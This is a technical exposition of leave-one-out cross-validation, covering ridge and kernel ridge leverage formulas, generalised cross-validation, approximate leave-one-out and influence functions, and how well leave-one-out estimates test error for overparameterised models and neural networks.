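### Ridge and kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)² + λ‖b‖². The derivation still works, because putting a point back with zero loss does not change the minimiser. We only have to replace H by

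H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The formula holds only if the penalty stays the same when we delete a point. Software that minimises the average loss plus a penalty gives the penalty slightly less weight relative to the total loss when n falls to n − 1, so refitting with it gives slightly different results from the formula.

A shortcut like this makes it quick to try many penalties. If we penalise only the slope in the five-point example, the leave-one-out error falls from 2.04 without a penalty to 1.48 with λ = 10, then rises to 2.34 with λ = 50.

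For kernel ridge regression, let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Then H = K(K + λI)⁻¹, and I − H = λ(K + λI)⁻¹. The factor λ cancels from the deleted residual, which leaves

dᵢ = [(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

This form also works for interpolating kernel models, where λ = 0, if K is invertible. One matrix inversion takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with n⁴ for n separate refits.

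### Generalised cross-validation

In 1979, Peter Craven and Grace Wahba, and Gene Golub, Michael Heath and Wahba, proposed replacing each leverage by the average leverage, tr(H)/n, where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries. This gives generalised cross-validation:

GCV = TR(S)/(1 − tr(H)/n)²

It requires only the training error and tr(H). We can estimate tr(H) without computing H by fitting the model to a vector u of random labels, each −1 or 1. The sum of the products of these labels and their fitted values, uᵀHu, has expectation tr(H).

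When leverages are similar, replacing each one with their average, as GCV does, makes little difference. With 100 points, 20 normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, GCV averages 1.25σ² and the leave-one-out error averages 1.256σ².

GCV and the leave-one-out error can differ widely when leverages are uneven. In the five-point example, GCV (1.96) is close to the leave-one-out error (2.04) only by chance. If the label at x = 10 were −3 instead of 5, the leave-one-out error would be 23.9 and GCV only 6.2, because GCV uses a leverage of 0.4 for that point instead of its actual leverage.

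Averaging the leverages, as GCV does, can also be an advantage. Golub, Heath and Wahba considered an extreme case in which each observation measures a coefficient that no other observation involves. Ridge regression then predicts zero for any deleted observation, whatever λ is, so the leave-one-out error cannot help to choose λ. GCV still varies with λ if the observations differ in precision.

### Approximating the deletion with one Newton step

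Logistic regression has no exact shortcut, because its loss is not quadratic. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, studied an approximation for models that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢᵀb) + λr(b)

where r is a penalty. Newton's method finds a minimum by repeatedly fitting a quadratic to the objective and jumping to the quadratic's lowest point. Approximate leave-one-out, or ALO, starts at the full fit b̂ and takes one such step towards the fit without point i. Write ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction at point i, and J for the matrix of second derivatives of the full objective at b̂.

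1. At b̂, the gradient of the full objective is zero. Without point i, the gradient is therefore −ℓ′ᵢxᵢ.
2. The second-derivative matrix without point i is J − ℓ″ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.
3. The Newton step multiplies minus the gradient by the inverse of this matrix. A standard identity expresses that inverse through J⁻¹, so we invert only one matrix for all n deletions.
4. With the generalised leverage Hᵢᵢ = ℓ″ᵢxᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢ, the approximate deleted prediction is

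xᵢᵀb̂ + (ℓ′ᵢ/ℓ″ᵢ) Hᵢᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)

For ridge regression, this gives the exact formula again, because one Newton step minimises a quadratic. In logistic regression, suppose a point with label 1 has a fitted probability of 0.80 and a generalised leverage of 0.2. Then ℓ′ᵢ = −0.2 and ℓ″ᵢ = 0.16, so the score xᵢᵀb̂ falls from 1.39 to 1.07, and the predicted probability with the point left out is about 0.75.

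After the fit, computing all the leverages takes on the order of p³ + np² operations, or n³ + n²p if there are more coefficients than data points. Rahnama Rad and Maleki timed approximate leave-one-out (ALO) on recordings from a rat's grid cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations. With 3,133 time intervals and 10,000 coefficients, ALO took 7 seconds and exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds, or nearly 17 hours. The two methods gave similar error estimates over a wide range of penalties.

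Rahnama Rad and Maleki also proved that the gap between ALO and exact leave-one-out is, with high probability, at most of order 1/√n times a power of log n. They assumed normally distributed inputs, a number of coefficients proportional to n, and a smooth loss and penalty whose combined curvature stays above a positive constant. Since the leave-one-out error usually differs from the risk by order 1/√n, the approximation adds little error. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error* (2020) shows that exact leave-one-out estimates the risk well in this setting.

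The constant in their bound grows at least as fast as 1/ν³, which is consistent with their simulations, where ALO became inaccurate at very small penalties. This happened especially when there were more coefficients than data points, because the penalty then provides the only curvature in some directions. The penalties that minimised the error were usually far above that range.

### Influence functions

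A slightly cruder approximation gives each training loss a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the full fit and 0 when example i is deleted. We compute how fast the fit changes as wᵢ moves away from 1, and assume this rate stays constant until wᵢ reaches 0. Statisticians call this the infinitesimal jackknife, and the rate of change is the influence function. Stone used the same approximation to connect leave-one-out with Akaike's criterion.

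The resulting change in the coefficients is J⁻¹xᵢℓ′ᵢ. The Newton step is the same vector divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ, so the influence function underestimates the change. For least squares, its estimate of the deleted residual is eᵢ(1 + Hᵢᵢ). For the point at x = 10 in the example, that estimate is −0.31, while the true value is −2.00.

With ten points per coefficient, the average leverage in least squares is 0.1, and the estimated change is typically only a little smaller than the true one. With two points per coefficient, the average leverage is 0.5, and the estimated change is typically only about half the true one. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report such underestimates even for logistic regression when there are about as many parameters as samples, and show that a rescaling that takes little computation greatly improves the predictions.

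### Where the Newton step breaks down

The derivation requires a smooth objective, a unique minimum with positive curvature, and a fit that has reached it. Each requirement can fail:

- The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, has no second derivative when a coefficient is zero, and it sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
- With a non-convex loss, J may have no inverse or may curve downwards in some directions. Refitting may also lead to a different minimum.
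- If training stops early, the gradient at the returned parameters is not zero, so step 1 is wrong. The effect of a deletion then depends on the whole training run.

The theory also assumes the penalty is fixed in advance. If the user chose λ with the same data, the approximation does not account for how each deletion would have changed that choice, so Stone's nested deletion is still needed.

### Penalties with kinks

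For the lasso, Rahnama Rad and Maleki replaced the penalty with a smooth approximation and found the limit of the formula as the approximation becomes exact. In that limit, we drop the inputs whose coefficients are zero and compute the leverages from the remaining, active ones. With squared loss, the deleted residual is again eᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ).

This treats the set of active coefficients as fixed when we delete a point, but it often changes. Until recently, the best explicit bound from analysing these changes was of order n^(−1/24), up to logarithmic factors, for squared loss with a lasso and a ridge penalty. Halving this bound would require about 17 million times as much data.

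In October 2026, *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out* improved the order to (log n)^(3/2)/√n for the expected gap. It covers penalties that set whole blocks of coefficients to zero, with the lasso as the case of blocks of size one. In outline, the argument for the lasso is as follows:

1. A coefficient is zero when the data pull it away from zero with less than a certain force. Deleting a point typically changes each force by at most order h = √(log n/n).
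2. Only coefficients whose force is within about h of the threshold can switch on or off. Each has a probability of order h of being that close, so about nh of them are, which is roughly √n.
3. Ignoring a switch costs little, because a coefficient near its threshold is either zero or close to zero. Each one adds an error of order h², so the total is of order nh³ = (log n)^(3/2)/√n.

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, p proportional to n, blocks of bounded size, a smooth loss and an additional ridge penalty, but it allows correlated inputs and heavy-tailed noise. The bound covers only the error from keeping the active set fixed, not the further error from replacing the restricted refit with a Newton step. Stellar Colosseum, a system of AI agents built on Gemini 4, found the first proof. The human authors verified and edited it, and the main theorem also has a proof checked in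 Lean.

A month later, *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (Bellec, 2026) removed the restriction to blocks. Its theorem covers every strongly convex penalty that is finite everywhere, lowest at zero and fixed in advance. The main obstacle was replacing J⁻¹ when the penalty has no second derivatives. Bellec applies a small force to the coefficients and keeps the directions in which the penalised solution responds linearly. The inverse of that response then serves as the penalty's curvature. This gives J⁻¹ for smooth penalties and the formula based on active coefficients for block penalties.

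Bellec's bound on the expected gap is of order 1/√n, with no logarithmic factors, and includes the Newton step. It requires normally distributed inputs, p at most proportional to n, and a convex loss whose slope is bounded and does not change too quickly, which allows logistic loss but not squared loss. The labels may depend only on one weighted sum of the inputs and on independent randomness. The proofs of these guarantees have been checked in Lean. Bellec notes that one version of the construction comes with no finite algorithm for finding the required directions, so the theorem may not lead directly to a usable program for an unusual penalty.

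| Result | Loss | Penalty | Gap from exact leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahnama Rad and Maleki | Smooth, including squared and logistic | Smooth | 1/√n times a power of log n |
| *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out* | Smooth, including squared and logistic | Blocks plus ridge | (log n)^(3/2)/√n, before the Newton step |
| Bellec | Bounded slope, such as logistic | Any finite, strongly convex | 1/√n |

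Neither of the 2026 theorems covers the plain lasso, because both require a ridge penalty or something equivalent. Bellec also proves the same rate for a version that applies one common correction to all points, much as GCV does. This suggests that individual leverages matter little when the inputs are normally distributed. However, the common correction requires the covariance of the inputs, which is usually unknown.

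### Large neural networks

The effect of deleting a training point is easy to approximate if only the last layer of a network is trained and that layer is a ridge regression. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) computed influences for such a model in 75 seconds, with 6,810 training points in each of five folds. Retraining without each point in turn would have taken about 24 hours.

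When all the layers are trained, the Newton step becomes unreliable. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) notes that influence functions agree well with retraining for linear models but not for deep networks. For language models, even J is too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such approximations by training GPT-2-type models with and without the examples containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

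Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead compute the exact influence function by differentiating through the entire training run. To test the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. These results require a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the data weights, and retraining that repeats the same random choices, such as the starting parameters and data order.

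MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction. The leave-one-out error involves n predictions, one at each deleted point, and each pass takes about as much compute as a training run, so MAGIC saves little over n refits. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by measuring combinations of predictions and reconstructing the individual influences from them. Their method did better than alternatives using the same compute on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, but they did not use it to estimate leave-one-out error.

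With this much data, a hold-out estimate is usually the better choice. Setting aside 10,000 of a million independent examples reduces the training data by only 1%, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the estimate is within 0.014 of the trained network's risk with 95% probability.

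## Does it predict test error when a model has as many parameters as data points, or more?

The leave-one-out error approaches the risk for ridge regression and similar penalised linear models, even when parameters outnumber data points. Experiments on kernel models that approximate very wide neural networks give similar results. The evidence for networks trained in the ordinary way is indirect, because a full test requires retraining the network once for every data point.

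A model with at least as many free parameters as data points can usually fit any labels, so its training error is close to zero whatever its risk. If its VC dimension is also at least n, the usual bound on its risk exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. As we saw, uniform stability does not help with interpolating models either. But the leave-one-out error is still informative, because we test each model on a point it was not fitted to.

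### When the fit is exact

An interpolating kernel model predicts with f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼk(x, xⱼ), where the weights c = K⁻¹y make f pass through every label. Every residual is then 0 and every leverage is 1, so the leverage formula gives 0/0. The kernel ridge version still works with λ = 0, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues showed in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019):

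dᵢ = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

We can also derive it directly:

1. Let K₋ᵢ and y₋ᵢ be the kernel matrix and labels without point i, and kᵢ the kernel values between point i and the others. The model trained without point i predicts kᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹y₋ᵢ there.
2. Let cᵢ = k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − kᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹kᵢ. Inverting K in blocks gives [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 1/cᵢ and [K⁻¹y]ᵢ = (yᵢ − kᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹y₋ᵢ)/cᵢ.
3. Dividing the second by the first cancels cᵢ and leaves the label minus the prediction, which is the deleted residual.

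For two points with K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and y = (1, −1), K⁻¹ = [[4/3, −2/3], [−2/3, 4/3]] and K⁻¹y = (2, −2). Dividing each entry of K⁻¹y by the corresponding diagonal entry of K⁻¹, 4/3, gives deleted residuals of 1.5 and −1.5. The leave-one-out error is therefore 2.25, while the training error is 0. As a check, a model trained only on the second point predicts 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 at the first, which differs from the label 1 by 1.5.

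If both labels were 1, the training error would still be 0, but the deleted residuals would be 0.5 and the leave-one-out error 0.25. The two points are similar under the kernel, so the leave-one-out error is low only if their labels agree.

### Why a few folds are not enough

In linear regression with more coefficients than points, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the linear model is correct, the noise has variance σ² and the true coefficients have squared length r². For p > n + 1, the expected risk is

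Rₙ = σ² + r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1)

The second term arises because n points give information about the coefficients in only n of the p directions. The third comes from fitting the noise. With fewer coefficients than points, the expected risk is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), as before. The table gives the full model's expected risk and the expected value of each estimate for σ² = 1 and r² = 4.

| Coefficients | Trained on all 1,000 points | Leave-one-out | Ten-fold | Five-fold |
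|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| 750 | 4.01 | 4.02 | 6.03 | 16.31 |
| 1,100 | 11.46 | 11.36 | 6.25 | 4.77 |
| 2,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 4.07 |

The risk peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the number of coefficients p equals the number of data points n, and then falls again as p grows, a pattern called double descent. Five-fold cross-validation trains on four-fifths of the data, which raises the ratio p/n by a quarter at any sample size. With 1,000 points, it trains on 800. A model with 750 coefficients is then almost at the threshold, and the estimate is four times the true value. A model with 1,100 coefficients is moved away from the threshold, and the estimate is less than half the true value. Leave-one-out barely changes the ratio because it removes only one point at a time.

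A suitable penalty removes the peak, and k-fold cross-validation then usually overestimates the risk. In *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error*, Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki simulated regression with 500 data points, 2,000 coefficients and a mixed lasso and ridge penalty. Leave-one-out was accurate, while three, five and seven folds all overestimated the risk, though by less with more folds.

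### What the theory guarantees

Low bias would be little use if the estimate varied wildly. *Consistent Risk Estimation in Moderately High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2019) gave the first rigorous proof that leave-one-out converges to the risk when n and p grow together, with more points than parameters. A year later, Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki removed that restriction for penalised models. If n/p stays fixed, they proved that

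E(LOO(S) − R(A(S)))² ≤ C/n

This is the same rate as for n fresh test points. It may seem surprising, because each point has a large influence when there are so many parameters. The argument runs roughly as follows, for inputs scaled to have length about 1:

1. Deleting a point moves the coefficient vector by an amount that does not shrink as n grows.
2. A fresh input points in a direction almost unrelated to that movement. With p directions available, its prediction changes by only about 1/√p.
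3. The covariance between two leave-one-out tests is a product of two such changes, so it is of order 1/p, which is proportional to 1/n.

The prediction at the deleted point itself can still change a great deal, which is why the training error remains misleading.

The constant C depends on the curvature of the objective. A ridge penalty supplies this curvature, but the bound grows without limit as the penalty vanishes, so it does not cover pure interpolation when p > n. The bound is also very loose. For ridge-penalised logistic regression with 1,100 points and 1,100 coefficients, the bound on the mean squared error was 5.74, while the simulated value was 0.0012. The bound's rate was much more accurate. With ten times as many coefficients as points and a mixed penalty, the mean squared error fell from 0.0156 at 40 points to 0.0028 at 200.

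These results are consistent with those of Bates and colleagues, who found that cross-validation hardly tracks the risk of the particular predictor fitted to the sample. As n and p grow together, that risk varies less and less between samples, so an estimate can be close to it without tracking the variation that remains.

For ridge regression, Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out gives, in the limit, the same risk as the best possible penalty. Their theorem assumes independent inputs with equal variance and a range of penalties that excludes zero. For the model with 1,100 coefficients in the table, their formula gives a risk of about 2.7 at the best penalty, compared with 11.46 for the interpolating fit.

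Sometimes the best ridge penalty is zero, even when the data are noisy. Hastie and colleagues studied such a case, in which the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Independent noise in many inputs adds roughly a multiple of the identity matrix to K, as a ridge penalty does, so no further penalty is needed.

More recent work uses leave-one-out to choose more than one number. Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares coefficient along each principal direction of the inputs by a factor that depends on how much the inputs vary in that direction. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026) uses leave-one-out to choose the shape of this shrinkage rule, described by a polynomial with m coefficients. The paper proves that the leave-one-out error is within order 1/√n of the risk for all rules in the family at once. The chosen rule's risk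 is within order 1/n of the family's best, because the risk near its minimum is a quadratic function of the polynomial's coefficients, so an error of order 1/√n in the coefficients raises the risk by only order 1/n. In every simulated setting, the method beat partial least squares, which minimises the training error over the same family.

### Gradient descent stopped early

Instead of adding an explicit penalty, people who train large models often stop gradient descent before it fits the data completely, which has a similar effect. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, studied this for linear regression with p proportional to n. They proved that the leave-one-out error converges to the risk of the current predictor simultaneously at every step of training, so it can also be used to choose when to stop. The true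 relationship need not be linear, but the step sizes must have a bounded total, so the theorem does not extend to training until the fit is exact.

Generalised cross-validation, the shortcut that replaces each leverage with the average leverage, fails at almost every point of the same path, even when the linear model is correct and the inputs are independent and normal. This may seem odd, because the shortcut works for ridge regression, and Patil and Tibshirani helped to prove in 2021 that this holds even in high dimensions.

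The two-point example shows the difference. K has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the labels (1, −1) lie along the second, slower direction. Let ρ be the share of the residual left in the fast direction divided by the share left in the slow one. Generalised cross-validation then gives

GCV = 4/(1 + ρ)²

In ridge regression, the shares are λ/(1.5 + λ) and λ/(0.5 + λ). As λ shrinks to 0, ρ tends to 1/3 and the formula gives 2.25, which is the correct leave-one-out error. In gradient descent with very small steps, the shares after time t are e^(−1.5t) and e^(−0.5t). As t grows, ρ tends to 0 and the formula gives 4, even though both methods end at the same interpolating predictor.

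With thousands of points, late in training almost all of the residual may lie in a few slow directions, and the error can be enormous. In an experiment with 3,000 points and 6,000 coefficients, Patil and colleagues found that generalised cross-validation deviated wildly from the risk, while leave-one-out stayed accurate throughout. (They give the risk after unlimited training as r² + σ², or 26 here, but that is the risk of always predicting zero. The formula for the minimum-norm fit gives 14.5.)

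The exact leverage formula fails for gradient descent too. Its derivation puts the deleted point back, labelled with the prediction made without it. This leaves a ridge fit unchanged but alters gradient descent, because earlier in training the prediction has not yet reached that label. Patil and colleagues corrected this by updating the label at every step. With 3,000 points and 3,000 steps, their exact method needs roughly a thousandth of the operations of training separately without each point, ignoring constants.

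They also used the deleted residuals to build prediction intervals. In a simulation with 2,500 data points, 5,000 inputs, a nonlinear relationship and heavy-tailed noise, the intervals contained new labels about as often as intended along the whole path.

### Is the smallest norm the most stable choice?

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, connected interpolation to the leave-one-out stability of Mukherjee and colleagues. This stability is the expected increase in the loss at a training point when we remove that point from the training set. An interpolating model has zero loss at every training point, so its leave-one-out stability equals its expected leave-one-out error.

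They proved an upper bound on this quantity and showed that, among all interpolating solutions, the one with the smallest norm minimizes the bound. The bound depends on the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Near the interpolation threshold the smallest eigenvalue is often close to zero, so the bound rises sharply there, as the risk does.

The bound is useful only for such comparisons. If k(x, x) is at most 1 and the labels are −1 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at most 1. The formula then gives a bound that grows at least in proportion to n, while always predicting zero would give a loss of 1.

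Rangamani and colleagues also conclude that the minimum-norm solution has the lowest test error of all interpolating solutions. This does not follow from minimising an upper bound, and their simulation contains a counterexample. The simulation has 200 points, 1,000 inputs and labels without noise, so the true coefficients fit the data exactly and have zero test error, but the minimum-norm solution misses about 80% of their squared length. Test error did rise in the simulation as they moved away from the minimum-norm solution by adding other vectors, and a learner with no information about the missing directions has good reason to set the coefficients in those directions to zero.

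### Neural networks in the kernel regime

In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that an infinitely wide neural network trained by gradient descent behaves like a kernel model. The value of its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, for two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at those inputs. In a very wide network trained with small steps, each weight moves so little that these gradients hardly change, so the kernel stays almost fixed. Such a network is in the kernel regime, and we can therefore compute its leave-one-out error from one kernel matrix.

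Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, compared the leave-one-out error of a five-layer network's tangent kernel with its error on separate test images. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). The two errors were already close with about 500 training images, and closer with 20,000.

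They then replaced a growing share of the 20,000 training labels with random ones. The leave-one-out and test errors matched almost perfectly at every noise level, but both were calculated against the original, correct labels, which required a modified leave-one-out formula. Someone with a noisy data set does not know the correct labels and can only use the ordinary formula, which estimates the error on equally noisy labels.

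To study double descent, Bachmann and colleagues used random-feature models, which are networks that train only the last layer and leave the earlier weights at their random starting values. With 5,000 digits in two classes, both the test error and the leave-one-out error peaked at a width of about 5,000. With completely random labels, accuracy stayed at chance for every width, but both losses still showed the peak.

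At the threshold, the model can fit every pattern of labels except those along one direction, given by a unit vector v. The deleted residual of point i is then

dᵢ = (vᵀy)/vᵢ

The squares of the n entries of v add up to 1, so many entries are small, and dividing by them produces huge residuals. Bachmann and colleagues showed that the leave-one-out loss is at least of order n if v points in a uniformly random direction and the labels are −1 and 1. With 5,000 points, their formula gives a loss above about 2,300 on at least half of all samples.

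The last experiment used four image networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Bachmann and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on 10,000 CIFAR10 images. They also tried the same networks with random weights in the earlier layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training sets.

| Network | Pretrained: test | Pretrained: leave-one-out | Random: test | Random: leave-one-out |
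|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| AlexNet | 57.6 | 58.2 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| VGG16 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 49.9 |

Leave-one-out ranked the networks correctly in both cases and was off by at most 1.8 percentage points, which makes it useful for choosing which pretrained network to adapt. But the comparison does not test interpolation for every network, because the last layer of ResNet18 has only 512 inputs for the 10,000 images.

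Bachmann and colleagues had wondered whether features learned from data would make the leave-one-out error too optimistic. There was little reason to expect this in their experiment, because the features came from ImageNet and the deleted images from CIFAR10. If a network had learned its features from the same CIFAR10 images, retraining only the last layer would leave traces of each deleted image in the other layers, so the network would no longer be tested on an image it had not seen.

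### Networks that learn their own features

Ordinary training changes all the layers, and the kernel changes with them. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the change in one network's tangent kernel. It peaked at 4.8 times the size of the original kernel and settled at 2.4 times. We can't expect a formula based on the starting kernel to give the right leave-one-out error for such a network.

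The leave-one-out error is still unbiased for the expected risk at size n − 1, as Litman and Guo also note, because the proof holds for any training procedure. The kernel results do not show how much it varies for an ordinary network. We could estimate the leave-one-out error by deleting a random selection of points, but each deletion gives only one test. With an error rate of 10%, 100 retrainings would still leave a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Rammal and colleagues made ten deletions per data set with ResNet-18, which is far too few for this purpose.

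Litman and Guo leave one example out of individual training steps instead of whole training runs. For each example in a batch of b, they compute a small gradient step from the other b − 1 and measure how much it reduces the loss on the example left out. To first order, the average reduction depends only on products of gradients from different examples, so it excludes each example's effect on its own loss. That effect makes the training error too optimistic.

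This leads to a simple rule for each weight. Let μ be the average gradient for that weight over the batch and σ² the variance of the gradients. The weight changes only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

Suppose one of five examples has a gradient of 4 and the others have 0. Then μ² = 0.64 and σ²/(b − 1) = 2.56/4 = 0.64, so the weight does not change. The step would help only the first example. If all five gradients were 0.8, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero, so the weight would change.

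This way of measuring risk from a single training run is exact only to first order in the step size, on average, and for examples the network has not yet used, though Litman and Guo describe it as exact. After the first pass through the data, an example left out of the current step has already influenced the weights. Litman and Guo offer corrections for repeated passes.

The rule did well in their experiments. A small network learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard training method. When they fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on preferences between pairs of answers, with 30% of the preferences deliberately reversed, accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.641. These experiments compare training methods, but they do not check whether the leave-one-out error of the finished network matches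 its test error.
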